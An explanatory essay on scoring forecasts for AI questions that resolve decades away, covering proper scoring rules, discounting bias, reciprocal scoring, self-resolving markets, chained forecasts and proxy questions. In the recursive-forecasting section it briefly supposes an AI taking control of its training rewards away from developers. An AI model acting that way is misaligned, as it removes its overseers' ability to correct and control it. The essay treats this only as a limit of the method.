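# How to reward accurate forecasts on AI questions that resolve decades away

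## Why distant AI questions give forecasters little reason to be accurate

Forecasting platforms, such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, are websites where people assign probabilities to future events and earn points, rankings or money for being right. Most questions ask whether something will happen by a stated date, and a forecaster answers with a number such as 30%. The platforms also run tournaments, which are sets of questions with prizes for the best performers. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), for example, the public could forecast the coming year's events in politics, AI and culture, and the forecasts standing on 17 January determine who shares a $10,000 prize pool.

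Rewards of this kind depend on resolution, when the platform settles the answer to a question and can score the forecasts. Questions in a yearly contest resolve soon, but many of the AI questions that matter most to governments and researchers take decades, such as whether AI will have displaced most human workers by 2060 or caused a catastrophe by 2100. A reward that arrives in 2060 is too remote to motivate careful work today, and under common scoring arrangements it can also push an honest forecaster towards the wrong probability. These are separate problems, and the usual fix for the second makes the first worse.

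### How a score can make honesty pay

A single forecast is hard to judge, because a forecast of 70% may have been right even if the event doesn't happen. Over many forecasts, one can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 30%, about 30% happen. But a platform that wants to reward people question by question needs a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The obvious formula, which scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened, can reward dishonesty. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with the question of whether a fair die will show a six. A forecaster who honestly answers 17% earns 0.72 on average, but would earn 0.80 by answering 5%.

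Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster's best expected score comes from reporting what they believe. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the simplest. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Somebody who believes the probability is *p* and reports *g* expects a score of

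*p*(1 − *g*)² + (1 − *p*)*g*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*g* − *p*)²

The first term on the right reflects how unpredictable the event is, which the forecaster cannot change. The second is the penalty for reporting something other than *p*, and it is zero only when *g* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a score of 0.21; reporting 90% raises this to 0.25. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. That rule is also proper, but it penalizes misplaced confidence more heavily. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if they are right and loses 2.3 if they are wrong.

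### A reward too small to work for

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe. How much work they put into forming those beliefs depends on the size of the reward and when it comes.

Suppose a sponsor pays $100 times one minus the Brier score, so that a perfect forecast earns $100. A forecaster whose estimate is 20 percentage points from the best available probability loses $4 on average. If some research cuts the error to 10 points, the average loss falls to $1, so the research earns the forecaster $3. Someone who answers a hundred questions and is paid next month may find that worthwhile. But people value a reward less the later it arrives. If the question resolves in 30 years, the $3 is worth about 17 cents today at a discount rate of 10% a year, and only $1.24 even at 3%.

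Discounting does not change which report is best on a fixed-date question, which the platform scores on a set date whatever happens. It multiplies the yes and no terms of the expected penalty by the same factor, so the same report still minimizes the total. Discounting therefore gives the forecaster no reason to lie, but it makes the penalty so small that they have very little reason to think carefully about the question.

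Prediction markets, where traders buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, also give little reward for accuracy on distant questions, partly because traders can invest in stocks instead. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* calculates that money in the stock market at 5% a year grows 131-fold in 100 years. If the prediction market keeps its traders' stakes in an index fund, a trader who also corrects a 5% mispricing ends with 138 times the stake. A trader who instead finds stocks returning 6% a year ends with 339 times. That last figure overstates the appeal of picking stocks, since beating the market by a point every year for a century is far harder than spotting one mispriced bet. But even compared with holding an index fund, the gain from 131 to 138 times the stake is too small to be much of an incentive.

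Traders don't have to wait for a question to resolve, because they can sell once others come to share their view. This works when evidence arrives steadily, as it does for global temperature, but fails when most of it arrives near the end. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of which party will win the US presidency in 2100, where most of the evidence will come in 2099. Long-term AI questions include both kinds. Test results and company revenues come in every month and change opinions about when AI will automate some job, but whether AI will have caused a catastrophe by 2100 could stay uncertain until shortly before the catastrophe, or until 2100 passes without one.

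### Why an early date pays better

Many AI questions, such as "When will AI do X?" and "Will AI do X before 2060?", have no fixed resolution date. The platform scores these open-date questions as soon as the event occurs. A question with a deadline can resolve yes at any time before then but can resolve no only once the deadline passes, which can stop an otherwise proper scoring rule from rewarding honest forecasts.

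Sometimes a platform's scoring formula gives forecasters a reason to be inaccurate. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examined Good Judgment Open, which averaged each person's Brier score over the time a question was open. If a question resolved early, the average covered only the early forecasts. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and if it doesn't happen by then, the question resolves as no after a year. A forecast for those two weeks makes up the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of the score if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 74%. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it knew of the flaw. Years earlier, it had raised the problem with the US intelligence agency whose forecasting tournament used the same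 kind of score, but the other participants voted against a correction.

The fix is to weight every day of the question's scheduled life equally, so that an early resolution earns only the points for the days that have passed. Metaculus does this, though it puzzles users who were right early and got a small score. Early resolutions can also distort forecasters' reputations. Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* gives the example of ten five-year questions, each with an even chance of resolving yes this week and otherwise certain to resolve no after five years. By next week, an optimist who puts 99% on all ten will have about five hits and no misses, because the misses take five years to appear. Metaculus therefore keeps an early-resolving question in its original medal period, so the optimist doesn't get a medal early.

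Forecasters' own impatience is a separate problem. Sempere and Lawsen quote a user in the top 1% of CSET-Foretell, another platform, commenting on a question about antitrust suits against technology companies. The user wrote that a yes would bring a lot of points, but a no would probably take five years, and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, work out how far such impatience moves the best report. In their simplest case an event can happen early, happen late or not happen, and the platform pays as soon as it knows the answer. Let *E* be the true probability that the event happens at all and *P* the probability that it happens early. Let *r* be the discount rate between the two periods, so that an early payment is worth 1 + *r* times a late one. The forecaster then chooses the report *G* that minimises

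(1 − *E*)*G*² + (*E* + *Pr*)(1 − *G*)²

because the early cases carry the extra weight *r*. The minimum lies at

*G* = (*E* + *Pr*)/(1 + *Pr*)

*G* equals *E* if there is no discounting or no chance of an early event. Otherwise *G* is higher, unless the event is certain to happen. For example, an AI milestone might have a 20% chance of arriving in year 10 and a 30% chance of arriving in year 40, for a total of 50%. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a payment in year 10 is worth 4.3 times a payment in year 40, so *r* is 3.3 and the best report is 70%. If the question is instead whether the milestone will fail to arrive, the best report is 30% rather than 50%. Where a question can resolve early either way, discounting can push the best report up or down, depending on the odds of each early outcome.

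For a "when" question the forecaster reports a whole curve, the probability *F*(*t*) that the event has happened by each time *t*. The usual score for such curves, the continuous ranked probability score, amounts to a Brier score at every date, added up. Hoga and Lehmann prove that an impatient forecaster who collects when the event happens does best to report

*G*(*t*) = *F*(*t*) × *A*(*t*)/*A*

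Here *A* is the average of the discount factor e^(−*rT*) over all the dates *T* at which the event might occur, and *A*(*t*) is the average over dates up to *t* only. Early dates have larger discount factors, so *A*(*t*) is never smaller than *A*, and the reported curve never falls below the true one. For an event equally likely at any moment in the next 30 years, the formula gives these figures:

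| Years from now | True chance by then | Best report, discounting at 5% a year | Best report, discounting at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 28% | 41% |
| 10 | 33% | 51% | 67% |
| 20 | 67% | 81% | 91% |

At 5%, somebody who privately expects the event in 15 years, as a median, does best to announce a median of just under 10.

### Do forecasters behave this way?

Nobody can observe a forecaster's true belief, so Hoga and Lehmann looked for the distortion in calibration. They sorted by hand all 2,005 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus as of August 2024. Of these, 775 had fixed dates and 798 were open-date questions that could resolve early only as yes. They then selected the 202 forecasters who had answered at least 40 questions of each kind. If impatience matters, these forecasters' probabilities should be too high on the open-date questions and roughly calibrated on the fixed-date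 ones.

In one study, forecasters overestimated the chance of events more on open-date questions than on fixed-date ones. When they said 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on fixed-date questions and 17.1% of the time on open-date ones. This gap barely changed when the study compared each forecaster with themselves, since different people could have chosen different questions, and reweighted the forecasts to balance topics, since elections have fixed dates and technological advances mostly do not. For events that happen 30% of the time, the average forecaster says 32.9% if the date is fixed and 36.4% if it is open. For events that happen 70% of the time, the figures are about 70% and 79%.

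Most of these forecasts were short-range, with a median horizon of 118 days, and only 3% of the open-date forecasts carried the AI label. Hoga and Lehmann expect a larger distortion over longer horizons, because in theory it depends on the length of the wait, but they could not measure how it grows. Sorting questions by how soon they resolved would fill the short group with events that came surprisingly early, which would make even perfect forecasters look miscalibrated.

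But the effect is larger than discounting can easily explain. The two-period formula turns an honest 70% into 79% only if *Pr* is about 0.43. Since *P* cannot exceed 70%, an early point has to be worth at least 1.6 times a late one. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a 118-day wait reduces a reward's value by less than 2%. People may discount points on a website much more steeply than that, or something besides discounting may explain the effect.

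Hoga and Lehmann grant that a cognitive bias tied to open-date questions would produce the same pattern as discounting. In reply, they point to 197 further questions on which only a no can come early, such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup. Forecasters gave these events probabilities that were too low, as discounting predicts, although the pattern was less clear and most of the questions concerned sporting and other competitions. A bias that reverses when the question reverses seems implausible to them. This rules out a simple habit of leaning towards yes, but not a habit of expecting too much upheaval, which would lead forecasters to put the probability of a coup too high and that of a team's survival in a tournament too low. A controlled experiment, which Hoga and Lehmann recommend, could distinguish this habit from discounting. Whichever explanation is right, readers of open-date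 forecasts have some reason to suspect that the dates are too early.

### Four remedies and their costs

A sponsor could raise late rewards to offset the discounting. This is the only one of Hoga and Lehmann's four remedies that would restore effort as well as honesty. But the $3 in the earlier example would have to become $52 by year 30, and the sponsor would have to know each forecaster's discount rate.

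They prefer to turn open-date questions into fixed-date ones, such as whether AI will have done X by 1 January 2050, and to pay nobody before that date. A series of such questions with different dates approximates the full curve of probability over time. This removes the distortion but fully restores the problem of weak effort, since an early yes now pays as late as a no. The rule also doesn't cover informal rewards, so a commentator who predicted an early breakthrough is still admired on the day it happens.

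Removing all rewards would remove the bias, but it would also remove forecasters' reason to work on their forecasts. It would also be nearly impossible, because reputation is a reward too, and most of the forecasts in the Metaculus study earned no money. The remaining option is to correct the forecasts afterwards. That requires knowing how far people misreport, which we can only guess while the cause of the Metaculus gap is unsettled.

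Hoga and Lehmann call the problem "inherently challenging" and relate it to the general difficulty of long-range forecasting. If the platform pays when the event happens, the payment date depends on the answer, while a payment on a distant fixed date is worth little now. Other proposals make payment depend less directly on the event by paying forecasters for agreeing with other skilled forecasters, scoring questions that resolve sooner instead of the distant one, or giving more weight to people with good records on short-term questions.

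### What AI adds

The outcome of an AI question, unlike that of a rainfall question, may change how much money is worth to the forecaster. The proof in Hoga and Lehmann applies whenever the score counts for more under one outcome than another, whether because of delay or for some other reason. Suppose a payout is worth *w* times as much to the forecaster if the event happens as if it does not. The best report is then *wp*/(*wp* + 1 − *p*). Somebody who sees a 30% chance that AI will make everyone rich by 2050, and who expects an extra dollar in that world to matter a tenth as much, does best to report 4%. If the event is a catastrophe that nobody survives, *w* is zero and so is the best report. This distortion opposes the one caused by impatience, and fixing the resolution date does not remove it. On an open-date question about a transformative event, both distortions are present, so a reader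 cannot tell whether the forecast is too high or too low.

Leaderboard points can reward volume over research. Astral Codex Ten relays a complaint from the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo that, under Metaculus's older points system, forecasters earned more by spending a second on each of a thousand questions than by spending an hour on one. Anthony Aguirre, the platform's founder, answered that Metaculus becomes more useful as people make more predictions, and that a good forecast still earned many more points than a bad one. The best lazy strategy is to copy the existing consensus, which leaves it unchanged. Sempere and Lawsen were more concerned. One of them, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months purely by copying. People who copy also seldom come back to update their forecasts, so the consensus responds slowly to news.

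Metaculus began to replace those points in late 2023. Its Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question, and Peer medals are based on a weighted average of these scores, so forecasters gain little by copying others. Baseline medals are still based on the sum of a forecaster's scores over all questions. On a question about 2060, though, the leaderboard won't show any difference between a copied forecast and a researched one for over thirty years.

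Until a question resolves, readers can judge a forecast only by the reasons behind it, and prizes discourage forecasters from publishing those reasons. Sempere and Lawsen report that the organisers of a $50,000 tournament on AI progress required at least three comments from each participant after a first round with little commentary. One top-ten forecaster described commenting less over time after realising that "it's better for me not to share."

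People disagree about how distant these AI questions are. The AI Futures Project, which regularly forecasts AI development, revised its dates repeatedly in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, had moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

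Their largest piece of evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate. In August, the AI-driven part of that speed-up had less than a 4% chance even in the group's most aggressive model. The forecasters had underestimated the speed of progress, whereas the Metaculus study would lead one to expect forecasts that were too early. A general tendency towards early dates is therefore not a reason to push back any particular AI forecast. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects similar revisions by other people and includes a section on the many sceptics.

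If forecasts that AI will soon automate research are right, questions about when this will happen will resolve soon enough for ordinary scoring. A forecast of 2027, for example, can be proven wrong by the first day of 2028. But questions about the world in 2100 will still take decades to resolve, and the people who expect the fastest change have the least reason to care about points a website will award them then.

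## Scoring forecasters against other forecasters

A platform that cannot wait until 2060 for an outcome can use peer prediction, which rewards forecasters based on how their forecasts compare with other people's. It can collect those forecasts today and pay within weeks, so discounting hardly matters. The payment also doesn't depend on whether the event happens, so forecasters have no reason to lean towards early dates or to ignore worlds in which money would be useless to them. But their pay is then tied to other people's forecasts, which may be wrong.

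### How reciprocal scoring works

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a peer prediction method for questions that resolve very late or never. The organiser recruits people with strong records in earlier tournaments and divides them into two teams that cannot communicate with each other. Teammates share their research and argue about it, then each submits a forecast. The organiser pays each forecaster more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median forecast.

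Neither team can see what the other is doing, but each knows that the other consists of careful people trying to work out the answer. The best way to guess what those people will find is to do the same work. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without consulting each other because each expects the others to choose it.

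Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can settle on an inaccurate answer. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each would answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. Any of these numbers is then an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by switching alone, and the organiser doesn't know which is the good one.

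The lazy equilibria disappear if one of the three always does the serious work and the other two know it, because anything but 500 million then loses the prize. This holds only if the prize is worth the work and everyone who does the work expects to reach the same number. The second condition is doubtful for AI, because people who have studied it for years disagree widely. The argument also relies on the all-or-nothing prize. When the target is a team's median, one diligent member among a dozen lazy ones barely moves it, so forecasters have a reason to work only if they believe that most of the other team is working.

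Karger and colleagues discuss four ways in which forecasters might depart from honest work:

- They may expect the other team to be biased and copy the bias. The safeguard is to recruit people known to be well calibrated.
- They may leave out something they know because the other team probably doesn't know it. Large teams help here. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.
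- They may be lazy. Organisers can require visible contributions to the team's discussion and have outside judges award prizes for the best reasoning.
- They may collude with a friend on the other team. Organisers can keep membership anonymous, watch how people reason and use more than two teams.

The figure for large teams depends heavily on the assumption that each opponent has a 10% chance of finding the fact. If the chance is only 1%, all 50 opponents miss it about 60% of the time. An unpublished result inside an AI company could easily be that hard to find, and it is the kind of fact a sponsor would most like the forecast to include.

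Forecasters can collude without knowing each other. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers repeatedly played a simple peer prediction game. They soon settled on false reports that paid better than true ones, while workers on a flat fee were more honest. The flat fee had an advantage because cheating was easy in this game and honesty took no effort. It would lose that advantage on a hard forecasting question.

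### A test on questions with answers

Karger and colleagues tested whether reciprocal scoring produces accurate forecasts by trying it on questions that would soon resolve. In early June 2021 they asked 1,284 people from the survey site Prolific to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the oil price, new COVID-19 cases in India and the temperature in Sydney. For each quantity, people gave a median and four other points of their probability distribution.

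The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. In the Brier group, $100 prizes went to the five people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes. In the reciprocal group, the same prizes went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters, people with top records in earlier tournaments on short-term questions. In the control group, a lottery decided the winners. The table gives the median participant's error, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better.

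| Group | Error of median forecasts | Error of full distributions | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On median forecasts, the reciprocal group did about as well as the Brier group (p = 0.40) and clearly better than the control group (p = 0.001). On full distributions, it also beat the control group but did worse than the Brier group (p = 0.03). The full-distribution result matters more for questions about catastrophe, because those questions concern the unlikely end of the distribution.

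The experiment shows that people work harder and forecast better when they have to match a skilled panel. Lehmann points out that it is weaker evidence about two teams that have only each other to match. Participants could reasonably assume that superforecasters knew more than they did, which gave them a strong reason to aim for the truth. The superforecasters were also competing for prizes based on actual outcomes, an incentive that no panel can have today on a question about 2060.

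The instructions may also have contributed to this result, since they told the reciprocal group that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. In several experiments with another peer prediction method, the Bayesian truth serum, researchers didn't explain the formula and told people only that honesty was the best strategy. Lehmann finds that this assurance alone usually makes answers more truthful. After reviewing more than 25 mechanisms, he calls the evidence for them "sparse and weak", largely because most are too complicated to explain to the people they are supposed to motivate.

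All ten questions resolved within four weeks. Nobody has shown that the method improves forecasts over decades, and a direct test would take decades.

### Two teams that agreed

In their other study, Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring as they intended, with two separate teams of about a dozen proven forecasters each. Over two weeks in the summer of 2020, the teams estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how much each of 13 policies or bundles of policies would change that number. Most of these questions can never resolve, because nobody can observe the deaths under a policy the government didn't adopt.

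The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Both thought a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives. Some of this agreement may come from the teams reading the same research. Astral Codex Ten, though enthusiastic about the study, says anyone asked to judge these policies would probably find the same leading paper and report its results.

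The forecasts of total deaths without any new policy could be checked, and they were too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but about 379,000 people died. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths. Almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. So two independent teams of excellent forecasters can agree closely and both be far off, and these teams would still have earned high scores under reciprocal scoring. The errors don't show that their ranking of policies was wrong, since a forecaster can misjudge the size of a pandemic and still know which measures work best.

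The forecasters had been chosen for their track records, but only 12 of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey after the tournament said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by 15% on average. When asked why, seven forecasters said that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four suspected the other team of bias, and three thought they had information that the other team lacked.

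### The pull towards common knowledge

Karger and colleagues also offer a mathematical model in which honest reporting is the best strategy. Each forecaster does research and gets a signal equal to the true value plus a random error. They want to be close to the truth for its own sake and close to the average forecast for the prize. Their best report is therefore a weighted average of their own estimate and the forecast they expect from others. In the model these two numbers are the same, so forecasters report their own estimate. A larger prize leads them to do more research.

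They are equal because the model assumes that forecasters start out knowing nothing, so every possible value seems equally likely to them. Real forecasters share much knowledge in advance, such as a published consensus. Karger and colleagues don't work out that case, but their formula can be extended to it.

Let everyone start from the same public estimate, 0, and let the truth vary around it with a variance of 1. Each person's signal has an error that also has a variance of 1. Someone whose signal is 4 should believe 2, halfway between the public estimate and the signal, because the two are equally reliable. But if the truth is about 2, other people's signals will average 2 and their beliefs will average only 1. They in turn will expect still lower beliefs from everyone else. If a share *w* of the forecaster's motive is to match the others, the report that is best when everybody reasons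 this way is

report = signal × (1 − *w*)/(2 − *w*)

With *w* at 80%, the forecaster believes 2 and reports about 0.67. As *w* approaches 100%, the report approaches 0 and reflects almost none of the research. A larger prize may still lead forecasters to do more research, but for any given amount of research, it moves the report closer to what everyone already knew. Better research reduces the problem. If the error variance falls to 0.1 with *w* still at 80%, a forecaster with the same signal believes 3.6 and reports 2.7.

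This is an instance of a general result that Waggoner and Chen proved in 2014. Paying two people for agreement elicits, at best, what is common knowledge between them. Lehmann illustrates this with a game in which players earn points for giving a picture the same label. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. The median of a large group may contain more information than one person's answer, which gives forecasters a better reason to reveal what they know, but they still have an incentive to report what others already know. On AI questions, that incentive would favour familiar published dates over a forecaster's new discoveries.

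### Paying against a better-informed forecast

Forecasters have less reason to fall back on common knowledge if they are scored against a forecast that contains much more information than they have. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) use this idea to design a market in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and report their own probability. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last report is then used in place of the outcome. Most traders earn money according to how much they improved on the forecast before theirs, but the final few receive a flat fee because too little new information arrived after them.

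If the previous forecast was *q*₀, the trader reports *q* and the last report is *r*, the payment is

*r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀))

A trader who moves the market from 30% to 40% earns 0.11 if the final report is 60% and loses 0.02 if it is 30%. Someone who simply repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, whereas under reciprocal scoring they can win the full prize.

A trader might still exaggerate to mislead the last trader, who sees the whole history. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this stops being worthwhile once enough independent information arrives between the two. The number of traders this takes depends on how much each of them knows, measured by δ, which is zero if a trader's information would look the same whether the answer is yes or no. Suppose that each possible piece of information has at least a 10% chance of appearing under either answer, and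 that the sponsor wants each trader to expect a last forecast within one percentage point of the trader's own belief. Their formula guarantees this with 52 intervening traders if δ is 0.1, and with 538 if δ is 0.01.

The proof assumes that traders are perfectly rational and indifferent to risk, start from the same prior beliefs, and can work out each other's information from the forecasts. It also assumes that every trader has at least a little information, and that traders' information is independent given the true answer. People forecasting AI who read the same papers and listen to the same few experts violate this last condition, so the last trader may just repeat an error they all share. Honest reporting is also not the only equilibrium.

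Another weakness is manipulation. A company that wants the public to see a low probability of an AI disaster could pay people to trade in its market. In an ordinary market, those traders would eventually lose money to better-informed ones, but here a manipulator who trades last decides what everyone else earns. If a tenth of the traders are manipulators, one of them will trade last about a tenth of the time. Averaging several late reports would make manipulation harder. If there were also a small chance that the real outcome would settle the market, honest traders could still expect some reward for accuracy.

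Srinivasan and colleagues call for empirical tests of their design. The closest evidence comes from *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020), which compared ordinary markets with otherwise identical ones that settled bets using only the market's own activity. The two were about equally accurate on average. Ahlstrom-Vij attributes this to a convention among traders of betting as if the truth would decide the outcome. This is encouraging, but the convention may not last once someone stands to gain a lot by breaking it.

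Chained forecasts link today's forecast to the eventual outcome through a series of shorter ones. Astral Codex Ten suggests this method for forecasting whether America's economy will be larger than China's in 2100. A market in 2095 would forecast the outcome, a market in 2090 would forecast the 2095 market's price, and so on back to the present. Nobody would wait more than five years to be paid. The chain works in principle because a rational forecaster who expects their estimate in five years to be 60% on average would already estimate 60% today.

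Traders in an ordinary market can sell early too, but someone who knows that a 50% price should be 52% gains only 4%. In a chain, the organiser can let people bet on which range the next forecast will fall into, and a trader with slightly better information might double their money. Both strategies pay only if evidence arrives along the way. Otherwise, forecasters at each link mostly predict that the next forecast will be the same as theirs.

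*Recursive forecasting* (Arun, 2026) proposes chains of forecasts for AI models that developers train with rewards soon after each answer. At each step, the model predicts its own next forecast, and the developers score the last forecast against the outcome. A bias that the model expects its later versions to share can build up. If each link adds two percentage points of optimism, fifteen five-year links add 30 points. Training on the errors at each step should correct this, but on a question about 2100 the final check comes only in 2100. Arun also warns that developers must still control the rewards at the end, so the method is unsuitable for forecasting whether AI will take that control away.

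### When a share of votes becomes a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. A later vote of the panel can settle this question even if people still disagree about how fast AI has progressed. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) originally presented the answers as probabilities, with the average expert giving rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%.

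In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (November 2025), Bouchard objects that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. Bouchard also imagines asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The share will be close to 0% or 100%, so someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should apparently answer 100%.

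The volcano example goes too far, because the best answer depends on the scoring rule. LEAP used squared error, under which the best answer is the average of the possible shares, here 51%. The best answer can therefore equal the probability of the event, but only if the panel will be unanimous and correct. In an example adapted from titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress and thinks that 90% of panelists will choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The best answer is then 36%. If LEAP had scored the absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%.

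One of the report's authors replied to Bouchard that the Institute was relying on the wisdom of crowds, as reciprocal scoring does, and that this kind of question lets it reward accuracy. The author defended presenting the answers as probabilities, but agreed that the paper should say they referred to the best-matching scenario and explain more clearly that it relied on the panel's collective judgement. In December, after further discussion with titotal, the Institute changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

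The new wording matches the question, but some respondents may have understood the question differently. titotal reports that one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted to reading it as a request for a probability. Ezra Karger, who worked on both reciprocal scoring and LEAP, defended asking about the panel on the grounds that it separates a stubborn expert's own view from what the expert thinks colleagues will say. He added that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, and titotal accepted this. But titotal doubted that a single question could separate the two views. An expert who answers 50% may think rapid progress is as likely as not and trust the panel to recognise it, or may think the panel will vote at random whatever happens. titotal would ask experts directly for the probability of each scenario, without a reward, and then add questions about the panel's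 vote that the Institute can score.

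## Nearer questions that stand in for the distant one

A platform can also reward forecasters sooner by asking a proxy question, which resolves within a few years and is informative about the distant one. An ordinary scoring rule can then reward forecasts on the proxy. In *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*, a talk at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Tereick uses the example of a distant question about whether AI will have superhuman abilities on a broad range of cognitive tasks in 50 years. The proxy is whether an AI will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years. But somebody still has to estimate how informative the proxy is about the distant question, and that estimate takes as long to check as a direct forecast.

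### What makes a proxy informative

A perfect proxy event would happen if and only if the distant event were going to happen. Tereick uses two measures from statistical testing to describe how far a real proxy falls short. Sensitivity is the probability that the proxy event happens, given that the distant event does. Specificity is the probability that the proxy event doesn't happen, given that the distant event doesn't. A question writer can easily get one at the expense of the other. Asking whether AI will have those broad superhuman abilities in five years gives almost perfect specificity, but sensitivity is low because the question would probably resolve no even if AI gained them in the following 45 years.

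Suppose *S* is an AI milestone that may happen by 2030, and *L* is a larger change that may happen by 2050. Forecasters give *S* a 40% chance. They think *L* has a 70% chance if *S* happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The other quantities follow:

- P(*L*) = 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40
- Sensitivity = (0.4 × 0.7)/0.40 = 0.70
- Specificity = (0.6 × 0.8)/0.60 = 0.80

A forecaster who reports 40% for *L* today expects a Brier score of 0.24. In 2030 the forecaster will move to 70% or 20%, with an expected score of 0.21 or 0.16. The average of these two scores, weighted by the chance of each, is 0.18. Learning the answer to *S* therefore removes a quarter of the expected error, and this reduction is the proxy's value of information.

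AI can also reach a milestone without the ability the milestone was supposed to indicate. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) treats a score above 70% on a set of programming problems as a sign that AI is strong at software engineering. A developer could reach that score by training a model on similar problems, and the model might still be unable to maintain a large program. Forecasters can allow for shortcuts like this one, but not for those nobody has thought of. If they lower the chance of *L* given *S* from 70% to 50%, learning *S* removes only a tenth of the expected error.

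Tereick would have experts write the proxy questions and forecasters supply the probabilities. An expert may know of a technical indicator that an outsider wouldn't think to ask about, while a good forecaster may be better at estimating its probability. A sponsor can pay the question writer as soon as the forecasts are in, because the question's value of information can be calculated from them. Or the sponsor can wait for the proxy question *S* to resolve and pay for the reduction in disagreement, by checking whether forecasters' conditional probabilities for the distant question *L* are closer together than their original ones. The two measures are not equivalent, although Tereick had guessed that they were.

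### Paying for the link

In the example, a platform can score the 40% in 2030. It can't fully score the 70% or the 20% until 2050, and it can score only one of them. If the milestone happens, nobody can check the 20%, which assumed it wouldn't. Metaculus publishes such questions as conditional pairs. It cancels the branch whose condition fails and scores the other like an ordinary question.

Cancelling a branch gives forecasters no reason to lie, because a cancelled branch pays them nothing whatever they report. But it weakens their incentive to do research more than discounting alone does. At 5% a year, a $3 reward due in 24 years is worth 93 cents today. If the reward depends on a branch with a 40% chance, its expected value falls to 37 cents. For a condition with a 2% chance, such as a particular kind of AI disaster, it is less than 2 cents.

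Tereick suggests rewarding forecasts of the link between *S* and *L* with a form of peer prediction, adapted from a "truth serum" that Radanovic and Faltings proposed in 2014. Each forecaster reports the probability of *S* and the probability of *L* given *S*. The organiser scores the first number in the usual way, then picks two other forecasters at random and finds which of them gave a forecast for *S* closer to the forecaster's own. The organiser penalises the forecaster unless that same person's conditional forecast is also the closer of the two.

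For example, Ana forecasts 40% for *S* and 70% for *L* given *S*. Ben forecasts 45% for *S* and Carla forecasts 15%, so Ben is closer to Ana. If Ben's conditional forecast is 60% and Carla's is 30%, Ana keeps her whole score. If those two numbers are swapped, she loses some of it.

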